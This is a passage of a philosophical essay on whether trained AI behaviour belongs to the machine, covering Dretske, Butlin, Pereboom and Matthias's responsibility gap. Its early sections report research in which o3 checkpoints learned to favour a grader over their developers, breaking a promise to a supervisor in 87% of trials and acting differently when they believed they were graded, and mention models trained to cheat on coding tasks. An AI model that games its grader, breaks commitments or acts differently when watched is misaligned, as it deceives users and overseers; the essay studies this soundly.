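The proof became famous because it succeeded. In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which someone asked Claude for a full proof and Claude failed to find one. It instead produced a smaller new result, which the company called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. To estimate how often models have new ideas, we would have to count all the failures, including unpublished ones. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the origin reading, unless, like Samuel, we count all the consequences of what people put in as theirs.

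### A model that sided with its grader

Alpöge wanted a proof and got one, though he couldn't have foreseen what it would contain. A harder test of the control reading is whether models also do things their makers don't want.

In reinforcement learning, engineers reward whatever the grader approves of and hope that the model learns to do what they intended. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that has learned to please the grader behaves the same way as one that has learned the intended lesson. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader and watching whether the model's behaviour changed too.

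Researchers generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and an OpenAI leadership that wants double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. Either kind of mark works equally well in the programming language Python, so a model has no practical reason to prefer one. If each copy tends to use the marks its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents needed to include both parties because, when the researchers had tried describing only one party's wishes, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

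The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Results for pairs without the grader changed much less.

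The next experiment used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
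|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior more in the late version than in the early one. The late version wasn't simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

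The team's blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose examples like this because they are striking, so the examples tell us little about how often this happens. The percentages in the table are better evidence because they come from about 300 attempts each.

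The study covers only one training run, and the versions it tested were not finished products. The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents might have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, though that wouldn't easily explain why the early and late versions differed so much. Another group, Redwood Research, had trained two models to cheat on coding tasks, and results from those models support the finding. On one feature of coding style, cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

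Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that aren't. When researchers interfered with its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

As far as the o3 run shows, the computer followed its instructions. The learning rule strengthened whatever scored well, as the engineers had written it to do, but this produced a tendency they didn't want. Wiener's story of the monkey's paw describes the same kind of failure.

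A defender of the control reading could reasonably reply that makers "could foresee" this, since researchers had predicted it years earlier. Working out what the grader wants helps in almost any graded task, so one might expect reinforcement learning to encourage it. The tendency should not have surprised anyone, but foreseeing a tendency falls far short of foreseeing what a particular model will do. The researchers had to run the late version to learn that it would break its promise 87% of the time.

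### How developers shape behaviour on purpose

The same experiment also shows how much influence developers have. By choosing different training documents, the researchers cut the late version's rate of broken promises from 87% to 9%. Companies use this influence deliberately. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 it reorganised the spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect human agency, and show care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

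Some of the guidance addresses the kind of conduct that Højmark's team measured. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells its model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test or a training run. A model that fully followed this instruction would have less reason to behave differently when a grader seems to be watching. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

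The Model Spec, however, is an English document, not a program. A processor can't execute it, and it affects a model only through training or as text in the model's input. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. When ordinary software fails a test, programmers can usually find the faulty line and correct it. No line of code in a language model corresponds to a sentence in the Spec, so when a model fails, OpenAI has to change the training and test again.

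OpenAI also doesn't try to specify every response. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI therefore intends its models to do things it has not thought of, provided they are the right sort of things. The control reading is partly true of such models. Their makers often get the general character of behavior they intend, but not always, and they can't foresee the particulars. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be in a similar position.

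### Why the execution reading survives

Neither the proof nor the broken promises are evidence against the claim that computers only execute their instructions. A language model calculates a probability for each word that could come next. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", the probabilities are 60% for "mat", 30% for "floor" and 10% for "roof". The software draws a number between 0 and 1. It prints "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "floor" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "roof" if it is higher, so a draw of 0.72 always gives "floor". The draws usually come from a formula that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, so with the same weights, input and starting number, the model gives the same answer.

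Users get different answers to the same question mainly because the software starts from a different number each time. Rounding can also make a difference. On most computers, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 to 0.3 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. When a company processes many users' requests together, its computers may add numbers in a different order from one moment to the next, and the tiny difference in the result can occasionally change a word in the answer. The order still depends on the machine's instructions, its state and everything it receives, so this variation is consistent with the execution reading.

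If Anthropic kept a complete record of Alpöge's sessions, its engineers could in principle rerun them, and Claude would propose a chain of √X links at the same point, though nobody knew before the first run that it would. People who take the proof as evidence that Claude escaped its programming assume that the rules can't have determined what nobody foresaw, which is the reverse of the mistake Turing described.

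The execution reading is true but explains very little. The instructions that run a language model are mostly multiplications and additions. They are the same before training, when the model prints gibberish, as afterwards, when it can help to prove a theorem. "It only carried out its instructions" is true in both cases, so it doesn't explain why the output differs, which is because training changed the model's weights.

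### Weights that stay fixed

According to the parity argument, machines learn through repeated feedback. This is true of a language model during training, but once people are using the model, its weights usually stay the same, and everyone who uses that version shares them.

A model can still learn while in use. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her team calls its Tuesday meeting "the kettle". The chatbot uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation, because the whole conversation is part of the input for each new word. This is learning from context, which Lake and Baroni's network used to work out the rules of an invented language. But no weight has changed, so if she starts a new conversation the next day, the chatbot will no longer connect "the kettle" with the meeting.

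Saved memory partly makes up for this. Some services store notes about a user, such as "calls the Tuesday meeting the kettle", and add them to the input of later conversations. OpenAI's revised Spec includes guidance on using such memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America. Each note is a separate entry that someone can read, correct or delete, so it isn't pattern storage and is more like a diary entry than a change in someone's synapses.

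Information in a model's weights can also affect it differently from the same information in its input. This is why Højmark and colleagues trained their models on documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the input. Capable models tend to distrust such statements, and one treated information about a grader's preference in its input as a trap. After training, a model recalled a passage about OpenAI's leadership as though the document were in its input, although nothing of the kind was there.

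A model with fixed weights is more like Henry Molaison, the patient who couldn't form new memories of events but could still follow a conversation, than like a healthy person. But Molaison improved at some skills with practice, so something lasting in his brain must have changed. The model doesn't improve in that way, however many conversations it has.

This is a gap in the parity argument, but companies can narrow it. A company can train its next version on conversations with the current one, and if it includes users' corrections, they reach the weights months later. Researchers are also trying to let the weights of large models change during use. Until they succeed, the argument applies much better to a chatbot's training than to the chatbot in use. If a user corrects a mistake today and the service saves no note of it, the chatbot may well make the same mistake tomorrow, as Turing expected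 of a machine that couldn't learn.

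## Philosophical arguments about whether learned behaviour is the learner's own

A thermostat turns on a furnace when a room gets cold, and a trained rat presses a lever when a light comes on. Most people would say that the rat does something itself, whereas the thermostat only does what its maker built it to do. If learning explains this difference, trained networks may be like the rat in this respect. As the last section described, nobody writes a trained network's weights, but that alone doesn't make the network's behaviour its own.

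### Dretske on the thermostat and the rat

In 1985 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that computers lack something essential to thinking because they manipulate symbols but have "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols" (quoted in Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, 1988). A calculator's "7" may stand for seven apples or seven debts, but only to the person using it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske described how learning could give an internal state a meaning that helps explain the learner's own behaviour.

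Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain Fred Dretske's central distinction between triggering and structuring causes with the example of a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is the warmth, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door in the first place. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather. The structuring cause explains why warmth makes this door open at all.

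Dretske's argument also relies on the idea of indication. One thing indicates another if the two reliably go together, as a wide tree ring indicates a year of strong growth. The bend in a thermostat's strip indicates the temperature, which is why an engineer connected the strip to the furnace. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain the wiring, but only because the engineer knew about it, so the strip's meaning comes from the engineer.

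The rat gets food only if it presses the lever while the light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. At first this state does not affect the rat's paw, but after enough rewarded presses it starts to make the rat press. If the state had indicated the hum of a fan instead, it would not have gained this control, because pressing during the hum brought no particular reward. What the state indicates therefore explains why it now moves the paw, and no engineer had to know about the state or connect it to anything. Dretske concluded that the state has come to represent the light and works as a simple belief, so the rat presses partly because of what it believes.

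### When engineers choose the target

The two spam filters differ in the same way. The written filter sends messages containing "lottery" to the junk folder because the programmer knew that the word indicates spam. The trained filter gave "prize" more weight because the word appeared in junk mail, which the programmer may never have noticed. Butlin (2022) makes the same point in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* about AlexNet, a network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet occurs with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of this correlation, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions.

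Engineers choose the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the outputs are and that training is meant to reduce. One might object that this makes the learning the engineers' tool, like the thermostat's wiring. But the experimenter also chose which of the rat's presses would earn food, and we don't conclude that the experimenter did the rat's learning, because choosing what counts as success is different from making the connections that achieve it.

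The experimenter, however, did not choose for the rat to want food. A rat starves without food, whereas nothing bad happens to the filter when junk gets through. The programmer's choice of target therefore doesn't stop the learning from being the filter's own in Dretske's sense, but it suggests that the filter has nothing to gain from learning.

Dretske seems to have accepted that a machine could acquire meaning of its own by learning. He wrote to Dennett that people could create an artifact that acquired such meaning, though not one that had it "at the moment of creation". Butlin is surprised that Dretske nevertheless wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because what a system has learned isn't artificial. The two remarks are compatible if "artificial" means supplied by the designer. A machine could then have real intelligence, but its makers couldn't have built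 it in.

### Dennett's objection

Daniel Dennett doubted that meaning that comes from a designer differs deeply from meaning of one's own. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her body. She can't steer it while she sleeps, so it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Another robot might persuade it to abandon her. If its states have only borrowed meaning because she built it for her purposes, then ours do too, since natural selection built us, in effect, to preserve our genes.

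This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that having a maker settles whether learned behaviour is the learner's own. Dretske would answer that selection explains the equipment an animal is born with, while learning explains what the animal later does with it. He accepted that this rules out innate beliefs. On his account, a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest has no beliefs about rivals.

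Dennett also reports an objection from Jerry Fodor. Dretske's account requires a learning period, in which a state gets its meaning, and a later period in which the state can be mistaken. Fodor asked whether a whistle blows when practice ends and play begins. For an animal, any line between the two periods is arbitrary. Most language models do have a clear line, because the company fixes the weights before releasing the model. The objection is therefore weaker for trained networks than for the animals Dretske had in mind.

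Lockery and Stich think that Dretske's theory suits animal conditioning but is a poor model of human thought. They give the example of a man who walks to the kitchen because he believes there is a beer in the fridge. He might believe this because his sister mentioned it a minute ago. No series of rewards has connected that belief to the walk, yet the walk is as much his own action as any other. So the kind of learning Dretske describes may be enough for a simple sort of belief, but people also act on beliefs they acquired in other ways.

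### Swampman and copied weights

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske's theory is one of several in which the content of a thought depends at least partly on functions. If those functions come from a history of learning or selection, a system with no such history has no thoughts. Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment is the standard test of this claim. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's matter turns into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

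Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it. Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that, in an informal survey of the author's colleagues, the case was their main reason for rejecting theories with this consequence.

Defenders reply that our reaction to Swampman comes from ordinary experience, in which anything that looks and talks like a person has a person's past. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out that the reaction weakens if Swampman appears on a planet where people speak another language, because his skills no longer fit his surroundings. Davidson also thought that Swampman could come to have thoughts after enough time among people and things, so Swampman might have them within weeks.

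The reply is reasonable, but I doubt it would persuade someone who is sure that Swampman feels pain when he stubs his toe. History clearly matters to some questions about him. If Davidson owed a friend £100, Swampman doesn't owe it, however vividly he seems to remember borrowing the money. It is much less clear that history matters to whether he is now thinking about the friend.

Trained networks make the Swampman case less far-fetched, because engineers copy them all the time. A copy on a new machine has never learned anything there, but its weights still have their values because of training, so it isn't a Swampman. Swampman's true counterpart would be a network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but on Dretske's theory its states would represent nothing. Anyone who thinks this network understands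 as much as the trained one can't also hold that learning is what gives a model's states their meaning.

### Butlin's case for minimal agency

Butlin accepts that history matters but thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet meets them, yet it isn't pursuing anything. It has a function, as a heart does, but that doesn't make it an agent. Butlin argues that a system is an agent only if its learning is sensitive to the effects of its outputs.

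When AlexNet is trained by supervised learning, it gets a picture, gives an answer and receives the correct one, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's output changes its situation, and the feedback is a reward instead of a correct answer. To do well, the system often has to pass up a small reward now to reach a position where it can get a larger one.

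Butlin's main example is a system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, which applies the temporal-difference error to actions. Suppose a game starts in a room with two doors. The left door gives 2 points and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a second room, where pulling a lever gives 10. The learner starts with estimates of 0 for the right door and the lever, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and multiplies the value of the next step by 0.9.

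1. In its first game through the right door, the learner gets nothing for the door, so that estimate stays at 0. It then pulls the lever, and the lever's estimate rises to 5.
2. In its second game, the right door leads to a room where the best action now has an estimate of 5. The error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25.
3. The right door now scores higher than the left one, which is worth 2, so the learner prefers it.

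Butlin calls the learner's behaviour instrumental because the learner goes through the right door for the sake of what this makes possible later. On his account, an agent must behave instrumentally and must have learned to do so. A robot programmed with the route through a maze behaves instrumentally but hasn't learned to, so it isn't an agent. A network that learns by supervised training to copy a skilled game-player move for move isn't an agent either, because its learning took no account of where the moves lead. A system whose weights engineers have fixed is still an agent if its outputs come from the right kind of learning.

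Butlin wrote in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. In training, their guesses don't affect what text comes next. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they run code, read the error message, try again and receive a score for the finished work. By Butlin's conditions, these models are probably agents. He allows that a method can qualify even if it tracks only how much reward eventually followed each action, not where the action led.

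It is less clear whether a model that gets a score for a single reply has agency. If each word counts as an output, early words affect the situation in which the model chooses later ones. But if the whole reply is the output, nothing follows it, and the task is closer to choosing among slot machines, which Butlin says isn't enough for agency.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. He thinks we may reasonably say that they act for reasons. But this is an undemanding standard for agency, which rats easily meet, and two papers from 2026 deny that language models meet more demanding ones.

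### Keshet on commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
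4. Language models lack both such states and this ability.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame only the deceiver, who was committed to a course of action and can answer for it. This seems right, and it would apply to anything we might blame.

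Most of the dispute concerns the claim that language models lack these things. Keshet argues that a model draws each word at random from the probabilities it has calculated, and that randomness is not choice. I agree that a random draw doesn't make anyone an author, but this describes a model at a low level. Whether a synapse releases its chemical signal is also partly a matter of chance, and someone who described a bride's vows entirely in terms of such releases would find no commitment in them. Her commitment, if there is one, would show in what she treats as a reason and what she does later. Keshet replies to a similar objection that the right functional organisation doesn't establish that a system's states mean anything to it. That is a fair reply to someone who claims that models make commitments, but it doesn't prove that they make none.

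His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training. In reinforcement learning, however, a model learns from its own sampled attempts, so its weights depend partly on what it did.

Better evidence for Keshet comes from behaviour. He points out that a model may write that people ought to keep promises, later justify breaking one, and be unable to reconcile the two. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the promise seems to have had little effect on what it did. People break promises too, but the promise usually still affects them, for example by making them feel guilty or offer an excuse.

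Keshet says that someone who makes a commitment can later recognise whether she has kept it, a condition that might exclude some people. Henry Molaison could make a promise in conversation and have no memory of it an hour later. On a strict reading, he could not commit himself to anything, which seems harsh. If it is enough to stand by one's word within a conversation, then it remains open whether a chatbot can make commitments.

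### Sarma on norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes a stronger claim, that no system of this kind could ever be an agent. The target is language models that learn from human ratings, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent must be able to be governed by norms, and not only open to judgement by them.
2. This requires treating some limits as absolute, so that no amount of anything else can buy a violation.
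3. It also requires an alarm that stops the system when it is about to cross such a limit, without first calculating whether stopping pays.
4. In a system trained on ratings, a single score combines all values, and maximising that score determines every step.
5. Such a system will trade any limit for enough of something else, and it never simply stops.
6. Therefore, it cannot be an agent, whatever its size.

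For example, if accuracy adds 100 to the score and pleasing the user adds 10, the system will give up accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 points for pleasing the user. Sarma contrasts this with a pilot who gets contradictory readings in a storm and stops relying on them because continuing to do so is impermissible, not because stopping scores higher.

One could question whether agency needs absolute limits. Many decent people would lie to save a life, and we don't think this makes them instruments. The argument's main weakness is its claim that maximising a score determines every step. This is roughly true of training, but a finished model multiplies and adds without calculating its score. For example, the network that learned clock arithmetic rotates numbers around a circle without measuring its error.

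Training with a single score can also produce an absolute limit, one that no competing tendency can outweigh. Suppose a network multiplies the strength of its tendency to answer by the output of a gate, a unit that passes on only positive numbers. When the gate outputs 0, the result is 0 whether that strength is 5 or 5,000. Gradient descent could find weights that make the gate output 0 in the right cases. Whether large language models have anything like this for honesty is an empirical question. Sarma cites the success of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, as evidence that the models' limits are only strong preferences. Jailbreaks are good evidence about those refusals, but they can't show that training could never produce an absolute limit.

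Sarma considers the objection that people are optimisers too. He replies that evolution selected for fitness but produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", creatures whose brains work by their own logic and don't calculate fitness from moment to moment. The reply is good, but it applies equally to trained models, because training selected for reward and produced networks that carry out whatever procedures earned it. If people are exempt from the argument because a system differs from the process that shaped it, the argument needs a further step to exclude models.

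The argument may even imply that some people are not agents. Sarma warns that professionals who must check AI output under tight quotas can lose the capacity to stop and become optimisers, though according to the paper they can recover it. Most of us would say that an overworked doctor was tired but still an agent, even before she recovered that capacity.

### What people did not choose

Nobody chooses their genes, parents or first language. If behaviour is our own only when we chose what shaped it, none of our behaviour is our own. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed conditions for responsibility that people can meet without having chosen what shaped them. The conditions apply to the mechanism that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation.

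The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons. A person acting on it must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral ones. For example, if a cashier who takes £20 from the till would see the risk of losing her job as a reason not to, she should also see the risk of losing her job and going to prison as a reason. She need not always act on the reasons she recognises. It is enough that the same mechanism would lead her to act differently in at least one situation where she had sufficient reason to.

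The mechanism must also be the agent's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as someone whose choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly resent or thank her for what she does, and base this view of herself on evidence. Children learn to do this gradually. A boy who hits his sister sees her cry, his parents are angry with him, and over the years he comes to see such anger as fair. On this account, people can own what they do without having chosen their upbringing, because it is how they learn to take responsibility.

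### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom thinks conditions like these are not enough. He published an early version of his argument in 1995, developed it in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later revised it. In each of the argument's four cases, Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum acts in character, endorses his desire, and can respond to reasons, including moral ones.

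- **The button:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he considers what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning selfish, and he decides to kill White.
- **The programme:** Neuroscientists set up Plum's brain at the beginning of his life so that he often, though not always, reasons selfishly. They don't interfere again.
- **The upbringing:** Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
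- **The ordinary man:** Plum grew up normally, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible when the scientists press the button. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. If so, the ordinary man isn't responsible either. Pereboom's explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in every case.

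Some philosophers reply that the cases differ. Kristin Demetriou argued in 2010 that the scientists, by pressing the button, take over so much of Plum's thinking that he is hardly acting at all. Fischer and Ravizza could similarly say that Plum hasn't taken responsibility for a mechanism that includes the scientists' intervention. This kind of reply works fairly well for the button but less well for the programme, because Plum then has a whole life to make his way of reasoning his own.

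Others think the important difference is that scientists intended Plum to be selfish, whereas nobody intended the ordinary man to be. Pereboom answers that we can replace the scientists with a machine that formed by chance and has the same effects. Most people's view of Plum doesn't seem to change much.

Michael McKenna accepted in 2008 that the cases are alike but argued in the opposite direction. He started with the ordinary man, whom most of us would hold responsible. If there is no important difference between neighbouring cases, we should at least doubt that the button excuses Plum. This is hard to believe when one pictures the scientists at work. But it shows that the argument depends on whether we trust our judgement about the ordinary man more than our judgement about the manipulated one, and I don't think the cases themselves settle that.

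### A fixed reward

Chandra Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that earlier events determine everything. Sripada imagines a learner whose reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to outcomes, favours cheese over grapes. The learner may end up with grapes by accident or from ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. It can't learn to value grapes more, because the reward is the standard by which it learns everything else.

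Sripada thinks that an agent whose reward function favours something wicked instead of cheese isn't truly responsible for its bad actions. Adding a second reward function to select the first only raises the same problem one level up, and adding randomness only makes the agent harder to predict. Giving the agent moral reasoning doesn't help either, since an agent rewarded for serving itself could work out what morality requires and have no motive to do it.

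The argument applies to machines that learn in this way, and to people if they learn this way too, which Sripada leaves open. People acquire new attachments, such as loyalty to the Detroit Lions, but he suggests that these build on inborn rewards like the company of a father and friends.

One problem with the argument is that it takes away credit as well as blame. A nurse who cares so much about her patients that she couldn't knowingly neglect one seems to deserve more praise for this, not less. A model's reward also doesn't determine its aims as neatly as in the cheese example. The engineers who trained o3 rewarded success at tasks, but the late version's behaviour came to depend on what it believed the grader wanted.

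### Applying the conditions to a trained model

A language model partly meets Fischer and Ravizza's first condition. If a user asks for a cake recipe and mentions that a guest is allergic to nuts, the model will usually leave them out, and it will do the same for eggs or milk. This pattern is understandable, and one could call the guest's safety a moral reason. In the o3 experiment, however, whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader preferred, which isn't a moral reason. A person who told the truth only when it benefited them would not meet the condition either.

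It is hard to establish that a chatbot's learned behaviour is its own. Training a chatbot to write "That was my mistake" does not by itself rule this out, since parents also train children to apologise. Ownership depends on whether the words express a view the model has of itself, and whether that view rests on evidence. A boy who apologises to his sister may have such evidence because he has seen her cry. A chatbot whose weights are fixed usually learns nothing from the complaint that follows its mistake, and much of what it writes about itself comes from text that others chose. It is also unclear what would make it fair to resent a chatbot.

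Critics of step 4 of the parity argument object that somebody designed the model's learning for a purpose. Pereboom's case of Plum, whom scientists programmed early in life, tests this objection. If the programming excuses Plum, the ordinary man has the same excuse, unless the scientists' purpose matters more than Pereboom thinks. If it doesn't excuse Plum, then having a maker with a purpose doesn't by itself excuse a model. Either way, the difference between people and models has to come from something other than the maker's purpose.

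### From the same learning to the same standing

A learner's behaviour can be its own without the learner being responsible for it. A rat learns partly as people do, and on both Dretske's and Butlin's accounts its behaviour is its own, yet nobody thinks it wrongs the shopkeeper whose cheese it eats. So even if brains and trained networks learned by exactly the same rule, and a network's behaviour were as much its own as ours is, it would take a further premise to show that the network deserves praise and blame as we do.

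The premise could be about the ability to consider reasons. An adult, unlike a rat, can consider whether the shopkeeper needs the cheese. This version of the premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can vary the reasons and see what changes. Language models also do best on this version, since they can at least discuss the shopkeeper's needs.

Whether learned behaviour is the learner's own, in the sense that justifies blame, could depend on whether the learner has something at stake. Blame usually threatens something the person cares about, such as her friends' trust or her opinion of herself. Rats have stakes too, in food and safety, but we don't blame them for what they learn, so having stakes can't be sufficient, though it may be necessary. Nobody has shown that anything goes well or badly for a language model, and a high score in training isn't obviously a benefit to it.

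Whether learned behaviour is the learner's own may also depend on consciousness. One reason is that blame seems pointless if nobody is there to feel guilt. Sarma deliberately leaves consciousness aside. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions don't mention it, though the two may have taken it for granted because they were writing about people. Keshet comes closest to requiring it, since he says the agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself.

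These premises would lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A system might respond to moral reasons better than most people do but feel nothing, or it might feel pain without understanding any reasons. If we discovered that the brain uses backpropagation after all, we still would not know which premise to accept.

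## Responsibility in ethics and law for machines that have learned

The people who made or used a trained machine might deserve blame for the harm it causes, even if the machine does not. But Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines escape their makers' effective control, and we usually excuse people for what they could not control. If that excuse covers both makers and users, nobody will be responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

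### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that such cases already exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. To control a machine, she must be able to predict what it will do.
3. When a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
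4. So neither of them has enough control over some of the things it does.
5. If one of those things causes harm, it is unjust to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else.

Responsibility for harm caused by an ordinary product depends on its operating instructions. If a man uses a candle and burns down his house, we hold him responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because no instructions, written or unwritten, warn that candles explode. Matthias thinks learning machines disrupt this way of assigning responsibility because nobody can write complete instructions for them.

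Matthias's first example is a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, so the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He then imagines a rover that learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. This rover falls into a hole too. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that his method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars, which was never part of his program. Since nobody was to blame for the first accident either, the example proves less than it seems to.

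In the second, better example, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer points out that the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. It may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but not that nobody will ever wait half an hour. Some errors are part of the design, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly.

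Matthias sets determinism aside, saying that society has to decide whom to hold responsible whatever philosophers conclude about free will. His argument therefore doesn't require the lifts to depart from their instructions. He accepts the execution reading, and his argument requires only that the control reading be false.

Step 2 is the weak point. A man who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway can't predict which car he will hit, but we blame him because he could predict the kind of harm. Matthias dismisses this sort of prediction. Even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors. This is true, but responsibility doesn't usually require a guarantee. A drug company can't tell which patient will suffer a rare side effect, yet we expect it to find out how often the side effect occurs and to warn people.

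So the gap is narrower than Matthias claims. It covers only harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, and such cases are hard to find. He imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The maker may never have considered galloping, but anyone who sells families a robot that experiments with its own way of walking should have foreseen that it could run into someone.

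### Models that stop learning before release

The weights of most language models stay fixed once the models are in use, so step 3 as it stands does not apply to them. Matthias describes two separate difficulties. The first is opacity, meaning that nobody can tell what a trained network has learned by reading its weights, so engineers have to test it. The second arises only in systems that learn while in use, which engineers can't fully check even by testing because the systems keep changing.

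The maker of a fixed model can test exactly what it sells. Suppose a company runs 30,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But with a million conversations a day, a rate just below that would still produce almost 100 dangerous answers daily. The company can't predict which conversations will go wrong, but it knows roughly how many might, and it decides whether to accept that number. The maker of the lifts gets much less from its tests, because after a month in the tower, learning has changed the lifts it tested.

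This calculation is seriously limited because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on its assessment of the grader, so a model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. Saved notes about each user also make conversations differ in ways no test covered. The model's opacity can therefore excuse a company for failing to foresee a particular answer, but it is a much weaker excuse for releasing the model.

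### Answering for the release

Matthias mentions in a footnote that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for selling them if it did not properly advertise the dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But for many learning machines, responsibility for the decision to sell or use them seems to be the main point, because people can often control whether something starts even when they can't control it afterwards.

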